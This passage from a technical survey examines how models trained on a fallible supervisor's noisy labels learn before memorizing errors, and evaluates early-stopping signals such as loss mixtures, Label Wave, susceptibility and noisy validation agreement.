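| 5% wrong, epoch 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% wrong, epoch 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% wrong, epoch 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

The observed figures are too close to chance to be real evidence of memorization. Baygorrea and Gomes correct their own measure of memorization for matches that occur by chance. The unusual result in epoch 1 is that the network did worse than guessing on the correct labels. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that the reversal extends beyond modular arithmetic, where chance is below 1%.

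Full-batch training is also far from usual practice. It makes one update per epoch, whereas training on MNIST's 60,000 training images with a typical batch size of 128 makes 469. Liu and Lu expect the early lead of the wrong labels to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different mislabelled examples and a step that fits one batch's errors seldom helps fit those in the next.

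Later in training, the modular networks pose a more serious problem for early stopping. They quickly fit the entire training set, including the wrong labels, but their accuracy on new pairs improves substantially only much later. This delay is known as *grokking*. A developer who stopped training when memorization began would have a model that had not yet learned the task.

### When test error falls twice

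In grokking, performance on new inputs improves late in training, whereas in *epoch-wise double descent* it improves both early and late. Test error falls, rises as the network fits the wrong labels, and then falls again. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) with first reporting this pattern in deep networks. It finds the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, but only in networks above a certain width.

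In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and tracked how well they fitted the correct and wrong labels separately. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network fitted only the correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. After that, its test loss fell again, even though it continued to fit the wrong labels. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well, but their test loss never fell a second time.

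The largest network here fit all of its training labels and still did well on new inputs. Researchers call this *benign*, or harmless, overfitting.

Whether early stopping helps depends on whether test error falls lower the first time or the second. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) found that this depends on the share of wrong labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, with up to 10% of the labels randomized. When less than 2.5% of the labels were random, there was no double descent. Between 2.5% and 5%, the standard network reached its lowest test error at the end of training, so stopping early gave a worse result. For a wider network, this range extended to 7.5%. At 10%, test error still fell twice, but the early minimum was lower.

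Stephenson and Lee suggest that images contain some features that are informative and largely unaffected by the label errors, but slow to learn. The formula from the previous section shows how this could work. In that section's example, the truth had size 1 and speed 1, and the supervisor's mistake had speed 0.01. Suppose the truth also includes another component, of size 0.3 and speed 0.0001, which the supervisor reproduces correctly. The student's squared error against the truth then falls, rises and falls again.

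| Size of the mistake | Error at *t* = 5 | Highest error afterwards | Error in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Stopping early avoids the mistake but misses the part of the truth that the model learns slowly, which leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Training to the end leaves a squared error equal to the square of the mistake. Early stopping therefore gives a lower error only if the mistake is larger than about 0.3.

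Stephenson and Lee tested their explanation by removing fine detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 strongest components. Double descent disappeared, but the networks also lost accuracy because the detail had been useful. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) similarly attributes double descent to several learning curves that overlap in time, and finds that it can occur even in networks too small to fit all their data.

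A signal could therefore identify exactly when memorization starts and still lead to the wrong checkpoint. Early stopping did harm here only at error rates below the 8% to 38.5% that Song and colleagues report for real datasets, so the practical risk may be modest. But this result comes from one dataset and one family of networks, and it used random errors, which are not typical of human supervisors.

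### Language models

There are fewer measurements for language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports learning curves for models trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and at that stage they gave the correct sum even for training problems that carried a wrong answer. They began to memorize the wrong answers only later, which is the usual order. By the end, they reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers but were still almost perfect on new problems, so stopping early would have gained little accuracy.

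*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an already capable model on a specific task. It flipped some of the training labels, then fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
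| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

A supervisor that flips 40% of the labels is right 60% of the time, so two of the three students clearly beat it and Qwen2 ended slightly below it. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, which suggests that individual scores are not very precise. The table shows that random errors can seriously damage a pretrained model, but it gives only final accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was still undamaged.

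Older work with BERT, a language model from 2018, does address timing. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Tänzer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on noisy labels to find names in text and identified three phases of training, which they called fitting, settling and memorization. A settling phase before memorization would make the exact stopping time less important. But Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that BERT withstands synthetic errors much better than realistic ones that depend on the input, which is consistent with the results on human image labels.

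### When the order holds

The main requirement is that the correct label be the most common one among inputs that the student treats as similar. This can hold even when most labels are wrong. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the true label still appears on 20% of the images in each class, and each wrong label on only about 9%. Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training image a random wrong label. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network learned to avoid the true class. With human supervisors, the requirement can fail at much lower error rates. In Wei and colleagues' 100-class dataset, only 40% of all labels were wrong, but the workers' most common answer for streetcars, shrews and pine trees was wrong, so a student has no reason to learn the correct labels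 for those classes first.

The task must also have patterns that the student can pick up quickly from many examples. Photographs, digits and, apparently, ordinary addition have such patterns, but modular addition does not. The interval before memorization is longest when errors are scattered at random among similar inputs, and shorter when they are concentrated on ambiguous inputs. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, slows memorization with little harm to learning from real data.

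Even when all of this holds, early stopping improves the student only if learning the supervisor's mistakes would reduce its accuracy more than missing the correct patterns it learns slowly would.

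## Signals from the loss, from changing predictions and from random labels

If a student learns the task before it memorizes the supervisor's errors, the transition should affect something a developer can measure. The average training loss is little help because it falls both before and after the transition. Researchers have instead looked at how the loss varies between examples, whether the gradient is larger than expected by chance, how often the student's answers change, and how quickly the student fits randomly assigned labels.

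### Two groups of losses

With ten classes, an untrained student gives each class a probability of about 10%, so its loss is about 2.3 on every example. Suppose it then learns to give the true class 80% and each of the other nine about 2.2%. Its loss is now about 0.2 on correctly labelled examples and 3.8 on mislabelled ones. Later it memorizes the errors too, giving the assigned label 95% on correctly labelled examples and 70% on mislabelled ones, which brings the losses to about 0.05 and 0.36. The gap between the two groups' losses has grown from 0 to 3.6 and then shrunk to 0.3.

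A developer does not know which group each example belongs to, but can estimate this from the distribution of the losses. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) do this with a *mixture model*, which treats the losses as draws from two overlapping curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. After every epoch, they compute the loss on each training example and rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1. Then they repeat two steps up to ten times. They use the current curves to calculate the probability that each example belongs to the high-loss curve, then use those probabilities to recalculate each curve's mean, spread and share of the examples.

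For instance, suppose the high-loss curve accounts for 20% of the examples and, at a given loss, is nine times as high as the low-loss curve. An example with that loss has a probability of 0.2 × 9 / (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1) = 69% of being mislabelled. The calculation needs no ground truth, but it assumes that a high loss means a wrong label, and a difficult photograph with a correct label can also have a high loss.

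Arazo and colleagues use these probabilities to change the training labels, not to stop training. The more likely a label is to be wrong, the more weight they give the student's own answer instead. They tested this on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The table compares the best epoch, which only oracle stopping can find, with the last.

| Labels randomized | Ordinary training, best epoch | Ordinary training, last epoch | Corrected labels, best epoch | Corrected labels, last epoch |
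|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 81.8% | 89.7% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 55.9% | 84.8% | 65.0% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 25.3% | 71.7% | 64.2% |

With half of the labels randomized, accuracy under ordinary training fell 28.9 points after its best epoch, so stopping at the right time would have helped a lot. Correcting the labels prevented about a third of that drop. When Arazo and colleagues also trained on blends of pairs of images, a technique known as mixup, the stopping time hardly mattered, since accuracy was 92.0% at the best epoch and 91.9% at the last.

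### From a mixture to a stopping time

Lu and He (2022), in *SELC*, use the gap between the two groups to find the transition. They fit two bell curves to the rescaled losses after each epoch and look for the epoch at which their means are furthest apart. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, that epoch coincided with the start of the decline in test accuracy at every error rate they tried. Two other distance measures, one of which also accounted for the curves' widths, were less reliable.

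The developer can recognize a peak only after it has passed, and so has to save checkpoints or train a second time. Lu and He train on the supervisor's labels until about ten epochs before the peak, then gradually replace the labels with a running average of the student's own predictions. With 60% symmetric noise, this raised accuracy at the end of training from 74.1% to 87.3%. That gain reflects both the new labels and the timing, so it does not isolate the effect of the timing.

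The gap is less useful for comparing students, because a small gap can mean either that a student has learned very little or that it has memorized nearly everything. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) consider the gap a fairly good signal for when to stop training within one setup. But they conclude from experiments with many networks that it cannot be used to compare how much different networks have memorized.

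A more serious problem is that the two groups may never separate. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compared symmetric noise with *pair noise*, in which all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong in each case. When the student had fitted half of the training labels, the losses on correct and wrong labels were well separated under symmetric noise but overlapped heavily under pair noise. The losses also overlapped in a collection of food photographs from the web, where about 18% of the labels were wrong.

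A simple calculation shows why. A student that recognizes every class but cannot tell which images have wrong labels minimizes its loss by matching the label frequencies within each class. Under both kinds of noise, it gives the correct label a probability of 60%, for a loss of 0.51. Under symmetric noise, each of the 99 wrong labels gets 0.4%, for a loss of 5.5. Under pair noise, the single wrong label gets 40%, for a loss of 0.92. The gap between the losses on wrong and correct labels is therefore about twelve times smaller under pair noise, even though the correct label is still the most common one in every class and the student gives the right answer every time.

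Song and colleagues decide when to stop training by looking at which examples the student has "memorized", rather than at the loss distribution. An example counts as memorized if the student's most frequent answer over the last ten epochs matches the supervisor's label. *Precision* is the share of memorized examples that have correct labels, and *recall* is the share of correctly labelled examples that the student has memorized. They propose stopping when precision equals recall. Neither can be computed without ground truth, so they offer two substitutes. The developer can stop at the lowest error on a small set of correctly labelled images, or when the student's training error has fallen to the supervisor's error rate, which the developer must know in advance.

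The error-rate rule gave worse results. Song and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the student fits all the correct labels before any of the wrong ones, but the rule does not depend on that assumption. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so they are equal exactly when the number of memorized examples equals the number of correct labels, whichever examples those are. Apart from the ten-epoch window, the rule finds the proposed stopping point by definition. More likely, the proposed point is not the best place to stop. In the example of the 1,000 emails with 200 wrong labels, the rule would stop at 80% agreement, but the checkpoint that was 90% accurate had already reached 86%.

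Arazo and colleagues ran into the overlap problem on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs whose wrong labels mostly name similar-looking garments. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on other images, and within one epoch it fit the wrong labels easily, which left the mixture model little to separate. They attribute this to the structure in the errors and the small learning rate. Their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with over 69% for ordinary training and 72.2% for the best earlier method.

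*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples by how their loss has changed during training. It trains two networks on differently distorted copies of the images. For every example, it keeps four running averages of each network's predictions, ranging from mostly early epochs to mostly recent ones, and computes the loss of each average against the supervisor's label. If the loss falls from each average to the next in both networks, and the networks agree at all four stages, the method treats the label as correct. If the loss falls but the networks sometimes disagree, it treats the example as borderline and uses a more forgiving loss function. If the loss does not fall steadily, it ignores the label and trains the networks only to agree with each other.

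On CIFAR-10 with 40% input-dependent errors, this sorting raised accuracy from 68.0% to 96.1%. Training only on the examples classed as correct gave 92.5%. However, ChronoSelect does not produce a stopping time, and these networks always trained for 200 epochs. The loss also falls steadily on a wrong label that is easy to fit, so the method can mistake such a label for a correct one.

### A gradient no larger than chance

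*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient instead of the loss. The training set is a finite sample of the examples the student could have seen, so its gradient would differ from zero by chance even if the average gradient over all possible examples were zero. The method stops training when the gradient is no larger than this chance difference would be.

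Let *g* be the gradient for one parameter, averaged over *M* training examples, and let *v* be the variance of that gradient between examples. If the gradient averaged over all possible examples is zero, then *g*² is about *v*/*M* on average, so the ratio *M* × *g*²/*v* should be about 1. Mahsereci and colleagues average this ratio over all the parameters and stop training when the result falls below 1. When training uses small batches, *M* is the batch size. Computing the variances adds about 25% to the computation needed for the gradient.

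The ten nearly identical spam emails from the section on gradient descent illustrate the test. The supervisor correctly scored eight of them +1 and wrongly scored two −1. Suppose the student has only one parameter, the score it gives to all ten. Under the squared loss, the gradient on each email is the difference between the student's score and the supervisor's.

| Student's score | Average gradient | Variance between emails | Ratio |
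|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Training stops at a score of about 0.33, which is on the correct side of zero for all ten emails. With 1,000 emails in the same proportions, the average would be more reliable, and training would continue until the score was about 0.57.

If the supervisor had scored all ten emails −1, the gradient would be the same on every email and the variance would be zero. The ratio would never fall below 1, and the student would copy the mistake completely. The test compares the gradient with its average over all the examples the supervisor could have labelled, not with the ground truth. It detects when the student starts to fit sampling noise, the accidental features of a particular training set. It may therefore keep the student from memorizing its training set, but not from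 imitating the supervisor's errors.

The calculation treats parameters as independent and estimates the variance at the current point in training instead of at the minimum, where the theory requires it. Different layers of a network can learn at different speeds, so Mahsereci and colleagues suggest applying the test separately to groups of parameters. In their experiment with a simple classifier on breast cancer data, the gradient test stopped training even though the validation loss kept falling throughout. The falling loss suggests that the classifier was still improving, so the test may have stopped too early.

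### How often the student's answers change

The Label Wave method of Yuan and colleagues is simpler because it tracks only how many predictions change from one epoch to the next. The count does not use the supervisor's labels directly, although the student trains on them.

The count should fall at first, as the student learns the task and its answers settle. It should rise again when the student starts to fit wrong labels, because these disturb its answers on similar examples. Lu and He describe the same effect with a bird labelled "airplane". Correctly labelled birds push the student towards "bird" and the wrong label pulls it back, so its answer can switch from one epoch to the next. Once the student has memorized the individual labels, its answers settle again.

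Yuan and colleagues call the unstable middle stage "learning confusing patterns". They tracked the student's predictions on correctly labelled training examples over eight consecutive epochs. After the best stopping point, the student misclassified more than half of these examples at least once. The instability therefore extends well beyond the mislabelled examples and a few difficult ones.

Label Wave averages the count over the last *k* epochs and saves a checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low. If the patience runs out before another low, training stops and the last saved checkpoint becomes the final model. Here is a made-up run with *k* = 3 and a patience of 2.

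| Epoch | Prediction changes | Average of last three | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | – | – |
| 3 | 12,000 | – | – |
| 4 | 9,000 | 12,000 | Save |
| 5 | 9,600 | 10,200 | Save |
| 6 | 7,500 | 8,700 | Save |
| 7 | 6,900 | 8,000 | Save |
| 8 | 7,200 | 7,200 | Save |
| 9 | 7,800 | 7,300 | Wait |
| 10 | 8,700 | 7,900 | Stop and return to epoch 8 |

Averaging keeps the small rise at epoch 5 from creating a false minimum. It also delays the signal past epoch 7, when the count itself was lowest. The method takes the first minimum rather than the lowest value of the whole run because the count may fall lower at the end, when the student has memorized everything.

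Choosing the number of epochs to average over, *k*, could be a hidden use of ground truth. Yuan and colleagues found that the averaged count correlated most strongly with test accuracy at *k* = 3 (−0.96), and choosing *k* for this reason relies on correct labels. But the choice hardly matters, because the correlation was about −0.94 at 2, 5 and 10 epochs. Without averaging, it was −0.86.

### How close Label Wave comes to the best checkpoint

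On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the checkpoints Label Wave selected averaged 81.61% accuracy, compared with 81.76% for oracle stopping. Results for other kinds of error are similar. The first two rows below come from one set of experiments and the last three from another, so comparisons are fairest within a row.

| Training labels | Label Wave | Oracle stopping | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
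| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 81.61% | 81.76% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% input-dependent errors | 80.49% | 80.86% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, human "Worst" labels | 75.98% | 76.23% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 47.04% | 47.48% | 0.44 |
| Clothing1M | 70.12% | 70.56% | 0.44 |

These gaps are small, but their exact sizes are uncertain. In two other settings, Yuan and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy for Label Wave than for oracle stopping, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence.

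A small gap also shows only that the method found a checkpoint close to the best one available, which may already have learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. In the set of experiments that includes the human labels, oracle stopping reached 79.99% with 40% symmetric noise but only 76.23% with the human Worst labels, which have about the same error rate. Label Wave came within half a point of the oracle in both cases, but no choice of checkpoint could remove the difference of nearly four points between the two oracle results.

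Yuan and colleagues also compared Label Wave with stopping on a validation set that had the same kind of label errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the validation method reached 80.29% accuracy with 5% of the training data held out, 78.94% with 20%, and 77.38% with 30%. Label Wave, trained on all the data, beat the 20% result by 2.67 points. When it also trained on only 80% of the data, in what appears to be the same setup, it reached 79.54%. That would mean about 2.1 points of its advantage came from the extra training data and only 0.6 from a better choice of checkpoint.

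The choice of training method can matter more than the choice of stopping rule. Liu and colleagues' method, which holds the network to its early outputs, reached 90.45% accuracy when stopped by Label Wave and 90.23% when stopped using a 5% validation set. Ordinary training reached only 81.76%, even with oracle stopping.

### When there is no wave

Yuan and colleagues say their method does not apply when there are few or no label errors, or when strong regularization prevents the unstable middle stage. The count may then keep falling until the end of training, so it has no meaningful minimum. They argue that early stopping may be unnecessary in these cases. Similarly, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), early stopping tends to help little when the labels contain no errors and the classes are truly separable.

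But a developer who does not know the error rate cannot tell whether the method applies. A chance rise in the count could still end training, and Stephenson and Lee's results show that stopping early can reduce accuracy when errors are rare.

A schedule that lowers the learning rate can also reduce the count of changed answers, even while the student is memorizing errors, because smaller steps change fewer answers. Yuan and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in their basic experiments.

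### How readily the student fits a random label

Forouzesh and colleagues test the student with labels unrelated to the input. They first compared two copies of the image classifier GoogLeNet, one trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and the other trained with half of the labels randomized. The first was 95.36% accurate on test images, and the second was 58.35% accurate. They then trained each network on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The more accurate network took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label, and the less accurate one took 2. When they used a correctly labelled new photograph instead, more accurate networks typically learned it faster.

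Forouzesh and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks trained first on partly randomized labels and then on completely random ones. As in the earlier formula for gradient descent, each component of the labels is learned at its own speed. A student that starts with correct labels learns their fast components thoroughly and must undo that learning to fit the random labels. The more random the original labels were, the less it has to undo. Forouzesh and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the loss after a given number of steps on the random labels. They show numerically, rather than by proof, that both bounds fall as the share of randomized labels in the original training set rises.

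Training each checkpoint until it fits a wrong label would be slow, so they designed a cheaper signal, *susceptibility*. Before training, they choose one batch of inputs and give it random labels. After each epoch, they copy the student, train the copy for one step on this batch and record how much its loss on the batch falls. They discard the copy, and the original continues training as if nothing had happened. Susceptibility after *t* epochs is the average drop so far:

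*ζ*(*t*) = (1/*t*) × Σ [*L*(*W*ᵢ) − *L*(*W*ᵢ′)]

The sum runs over epochs *i* = 1 to *t*. *L* is the loss on the random batch, *W*ᵢ denotes the student's parameters at epoch *i*, and *W*ᵢ′ denotes the copy's parameters after its extra step. The inputs can come from the training set, so the method needs no additional data.

Averaging over all the epochs keeps the signal usable when the learning rate is so small that a single step has almost no effect, but it also makes the signal slow to respond. Suppose the loss drops by 0.10 in each of the first 50 epochs and by 0.40 in each epoch after that. Susceptibility rises from 0.10 to only about 0.106 after the first larger drop, and to 0.15 after ten. To time the transition, a developer should look for the point where susceptibility starts to rise, rather than wait for it to reach a high value.

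Forouzesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.884 between susceptibility and the share of wrong training labels that the student had fitted, across a range of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomized. In a ResNet, both quantities rose sharply at the same point, so susceptibility would have identified a good time to stop training. In an EfficientNet, another image classifier, susceptibility pointed to the last checkpoint, and the fit to the wrong labels supported that choice.

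The correlation of 0.884 was computed across many networks, so it does not directly measure how well susceptibility can detect when a model starts to learn mistakes within a single run. In a narrower comparison of one five-layer network trained in three different ways, the correlation was 0.636.

### Choosing between resistant models

A student with low susceptibility can still be inaccurate. For example, a student that gives the same answer to every input may resist random labels without having learned anything. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore also measure training accuracy, the share of the supervisor's labels that the student reproduces on the training set. They split their CIFAR-10 models at the average value of each measure. The table gives the mean test accuracy of each group.

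| | Low susceptibility | High susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy | 76% | 70.6% |
| Low training accuracy | 52.5% | 58.2% |

Low susceptibility was a good sign in models with high training accuracy but a bad sign in the others, presumably because many of those had learned little. Removing the half of the models with the highest susceptibility also raised the correlation between training accuracy and test accuracy from 0.608 to 0.951. A developer could then have some confidence in choosing the remaining model with the highest training accuracy.

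For comparison, Forouzesh and colleagues used the ground truth to select models that fitted many of the correct labels and few of the wrong ones. These models had an average test accuracy of 77.93%, compared with 76.15% for those selected with susceptibility and training accuracy. The gap of 1.78 points is not the loss relative to oracle stopping, because it compares group averages rather than the best checkpoint of a run. Accuracy also varied widely within the groups, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 6.3 points.

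The method also helped with real label errors. Among models with high training accuracy on Clothing1M, those with low susceptibility were 61.8% accurate on average, compared with 57.9% for those with high susceptibility. With human labels for CIFAR-10, the averages were 87.2% and 85.4%. Forouzesh and colleagues did not measure how many wrong labels the models had fitted in these experiments, so the results show that susceptibility helps to select accurate models, but not that it tracks the fitting of human errors.

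The student has to memorize the random batch to fit it, so susceptibility tests how prone the student is to memorization. A student that has learned a consistent but mistaken rule could resist random labels as strongly as one that has learned the correct one.

### A guarantee from random labels

Susceptibility keeps the random labels out of the student's training. In *RATT* (2021), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues add examples with random labels to the training set and use the student's failure to fit them as evidence that it has learned the task.

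Suppose a developer adds inputs with coin-flip labels to a larger set of correctly labelled examples for a two-class task. After training, the student disagrees with 2% of the original labels and 48% of the random ones. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the student should disagree with about 2% of those too, since they are no different from the original examples. It must then disagree with about 94% of the wrong random labels to reach 48% overall. With only two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means giving the right answer, so the student is right on about 94% of these inputs despite having trained on the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new inputs should therefore be at least about 94%.

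In general, if the student disagrees with a share *e* of the original labels and a share *r* of the random ones, its error on new inputs should be at most about *e* + 1 − 2*r*, plus an allowance for chance. The guarantee is strong when *r* is close to one half and weakens quickly as the student memorizes the random labels. If *r* fell to 30% in the example above, the guaranteed accuracy would be only about 58%. A developer could use this limit to choose a checkpoint that fits the original labels well but has not yet fitted the random ones.

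The theorem applies to a student that makes as few errors as possible on the combined training set. It also assumes that the original labels are correct, so it doesn't suit a fallible supervisor. The same reasoning still works if the supervisor's labels replace the correct ones, but it then limits how often the student will disagree with the *supervisor* on new inputs. The student has to reproduce the supervisor's labels but not the random ones, so one that had learned all of the supervisor's predictable errors could receive an excellent guarantee.

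## Agreement with the supervisor on new data and agreement between models

A developer can directly measure how often the student agrees with the supervisor on new inputs by holding out some of the supervisor's labelled examples as a validation set. Memorizing random errors cannot raise this agreement, and the agreement can fall when memorization begins. Toner and Storkey propose stopping training when it no longer rises, a method they call *noisy early stopping*.

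### How wrong labels can rank checkpoints correctly

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of emails at random. The errors don't depend on what the emails say, so a student is as accurate on new emails the supervisor got wrong as on those it got right. Call that accuracy *a*. The student agrees with the supervisor when both are right or, since there are only two labels, when both are wrong. Agreement is therefore 0.8 × *a* + 0.2 × (1 − *a*), or 0.2 + 0.6 × *a*. If accuracy falls by 10 points, agreement falls by 6, so both peak at the same checkpoint.

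The same reasoning works for *c* classes when a share *r* of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other *c* − 1 classes. Let *e* be the student's error against the ground truth. When the student is right, it fails to match the supervisor's label with probability *r*. When it is wrong, the supervisor happens to have chosen the same wrong class with probability *r*/(*c* − 1), so the student fails to match with probability 1 − *r*/(*c* − 1). Its error against the supervisor's labels is therefore

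noisy error = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × (1 − *r*/(*c* − 1)) = *e* × (1 − *cr*/(*c* − 1)) + *r*

With two classes and *r* = 0.2, this is 0.6 × *e* + 0.2. The coefficient of *e* is positive whenever *r* is below (*c* − 1)/*c*, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Below that limit, the checkpoint with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest true error. When Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with 36% of the labels wrong, its results after each epoch fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

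The line gets flatter as the error rate rises. In the harshest test, 80% of the MNIST labels were replaced with random digits. About 72% of all labels were then wrong, because a random digit is right a tenth of the time. The slope is then 0.2, so a 5-point loss of clean accuracy lowers held-out agreement by only 1 point, a drop that could easily go unnoticed on a small validation set.

### When the ranking goes wrong

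Toner and Storkey summarize their theory in five facts. The first is the relation above. The second is that the noise this relation covers is the only kind for which held-out agreement always picks the best model. For any other kind, held-out agreement picks the wrong model for at least one task and set of candidate models.

The third fact holds whenever the noise is class-preserving, meaning that the correct label is still the most probable one for every possible input. If one of the candidates is as accurate as any classifier could be, no other candidate agrees with the supervisor more often. But a real training run seldom contains a perfect checkpoint, and under class-preserving noise, agreement with the supervisor can rank imperfect checkpoints in the wrong order. Suppose half of all emails are clear and half are ambiguous, and the supervisor mislabels 5% of the clear ones and 45% of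 the ambiguous ones.

| | Correct on clear emails | Correct on ambiguous emails | Clean accuracy | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 98% | 60% | 79% | 72.1% |
| Checkpoint B | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 71.8% |

Checkpoint A agrees more with the supervisor although it is 8.5 points less accurate. Each point of accuracy on clear emails adds 0.9 points of agreement, but each point on ambiguous emails adds only 0.1, because the supervisor's labels for those are close to random.

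The fourth fact generalizes this. When label errors are symmetric but more frequent on some inputs than on others, the noisy error has an extra term, *c*/(*c* − 1) times the covariance between the label error rate at an input and the student's chance of being right there. If the covariance is zero for every checkpoint, the ranking is correct again. This is unlikely for students trained on these labels, since they will tend to be least accurate where the labels are worst.

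The fifth fact bounds how much accuracy the method can lose when errors depend on the class, but the bound is loose. If 40% of each class is mislabeled as one particular other class, and the highest held-out agreement in the run is 50%, the chosen checkpoint could be up to 33.3 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

Class-dependent errors can make held-out agreement misleading, because a student that repeats the supervisor's common mistakes gets higher agreement. In Toner and Storkey's three-class example, the supervisor gives every input the correct label 60% of the time, one wrong label 35% of the time and the other 5%. Two students are each right on 60% of inputs. The one that otherwise gives the common wrong label has 50% agreement, and the one that otherwise gives the rare wrong label has 38%. By the same arithmetic, a third student that was right on 65% of inputs and otherwise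 gave the rare wrong label would have about 41% agreement, so it would rank below the first student despite being more accurate.

### Noisy early stopping in practice

The method usually worked in experiments, although this theory predicts that it should often fail outside symmetric noise. Toner and Storkey used ten datasets with artificial label errors, six loss functions and a patience of ten epochs. They compared validation on flawed labels with validation on correct labels and with no early stopping. These are some of the final accuracies for cross-entropy.

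| Training labels | Flawed validation labels | Correct validation labels | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% replaced at random | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% confusion between similar classes | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| EMNIST, errors supplied by a weak classifier | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

Flawed validation labels did as well as correct ones in 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss function. This criterion was generous because it counted any two results with overlapping uncertainty ranges as a match. With a squared-error loss on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, flawed labels gave 53.9% and correct ones 75.1%, which counted as a match because the first figure varied by 28 points between runs. Two of the six loss functions also use the rates at which the supervisor confuses each class with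 every other. The experimenters mostly supplied the true rates, which a developer without ground truth would not have.

Noisy early stopping beat training to the end in 75% of combinations. On CIFAR-10 with confusions between similar classes, such as trucks labelled "automobile", it did worse with all six loss functions, by 0.2 to 9.9 points. Stopping on correct validation labels also did worse there with every loss function, so errors in the validation labels can't be the main cause. More likely, ten epochs of patience were too few, and training ended before a later improvement.

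The method's success seems to depend on how neural networks train. Toner and Storkey generated an artificial three-class dataset, gave about 42% of the examples the label of the next class, and fitted decision trees of increasing depth. The depth with the highest held-out agreement had a clean accuracy 18 points below that of the best depth. When they trained a neural network on the same data, agreement and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

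They offer a partial explanation. If every kind of mistake, popular or rare, becomes less frequent until the same epoch and more frequent afterwards, no checkpoint can gain agreement by trading rare mistakes for popular ones, so the two peaks must coincide. In a three-digit version of MNIST, the network gave the second most likely label least often at epoch 5 and the least likely label least often at epoch 6. They saw a similar pattern with five classes of CIFAR. Why networks behave this way remains unexplained.

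### Mistakes the supervisor always makes

The good results end abruptly when the noise stops being class-preserving, that is, when the correct label is no longer the most likely one. In one of Toner and Storkey's MNIST experiments, the supervisor labelled a 2 as "0" with probability *r*, as "1" with probability *r*, and correctly with probability 1 − 2*r*, so the three labels were equally likely at *r* = 1/3. Flawed and correct validation labels gave equally accurate models until *r* reached 1/3, after which the models' accuracies diverged at once.

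The condition applies to each input separately, so high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that the supervisor's noise is class-preserving. If 1% of emails are genuine invoices and the supervisor marks all of them as spam but labels every other email correctly, it is 99% accurate and still breaks the condition. If the supervisor is a model that always gives the same input the same label, every mistake breaks the condition, because the wrong label is the only one that input ever gets.

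In practice, the student cannot distinguish every input from similar ones, so sparse mistakes among similar inputs may still act like random mistakes. Held-out agreement can then show when the student starts to memorize them, but it cannot reveal a consistent mistake like the rule about invoices.

### Comparing two students

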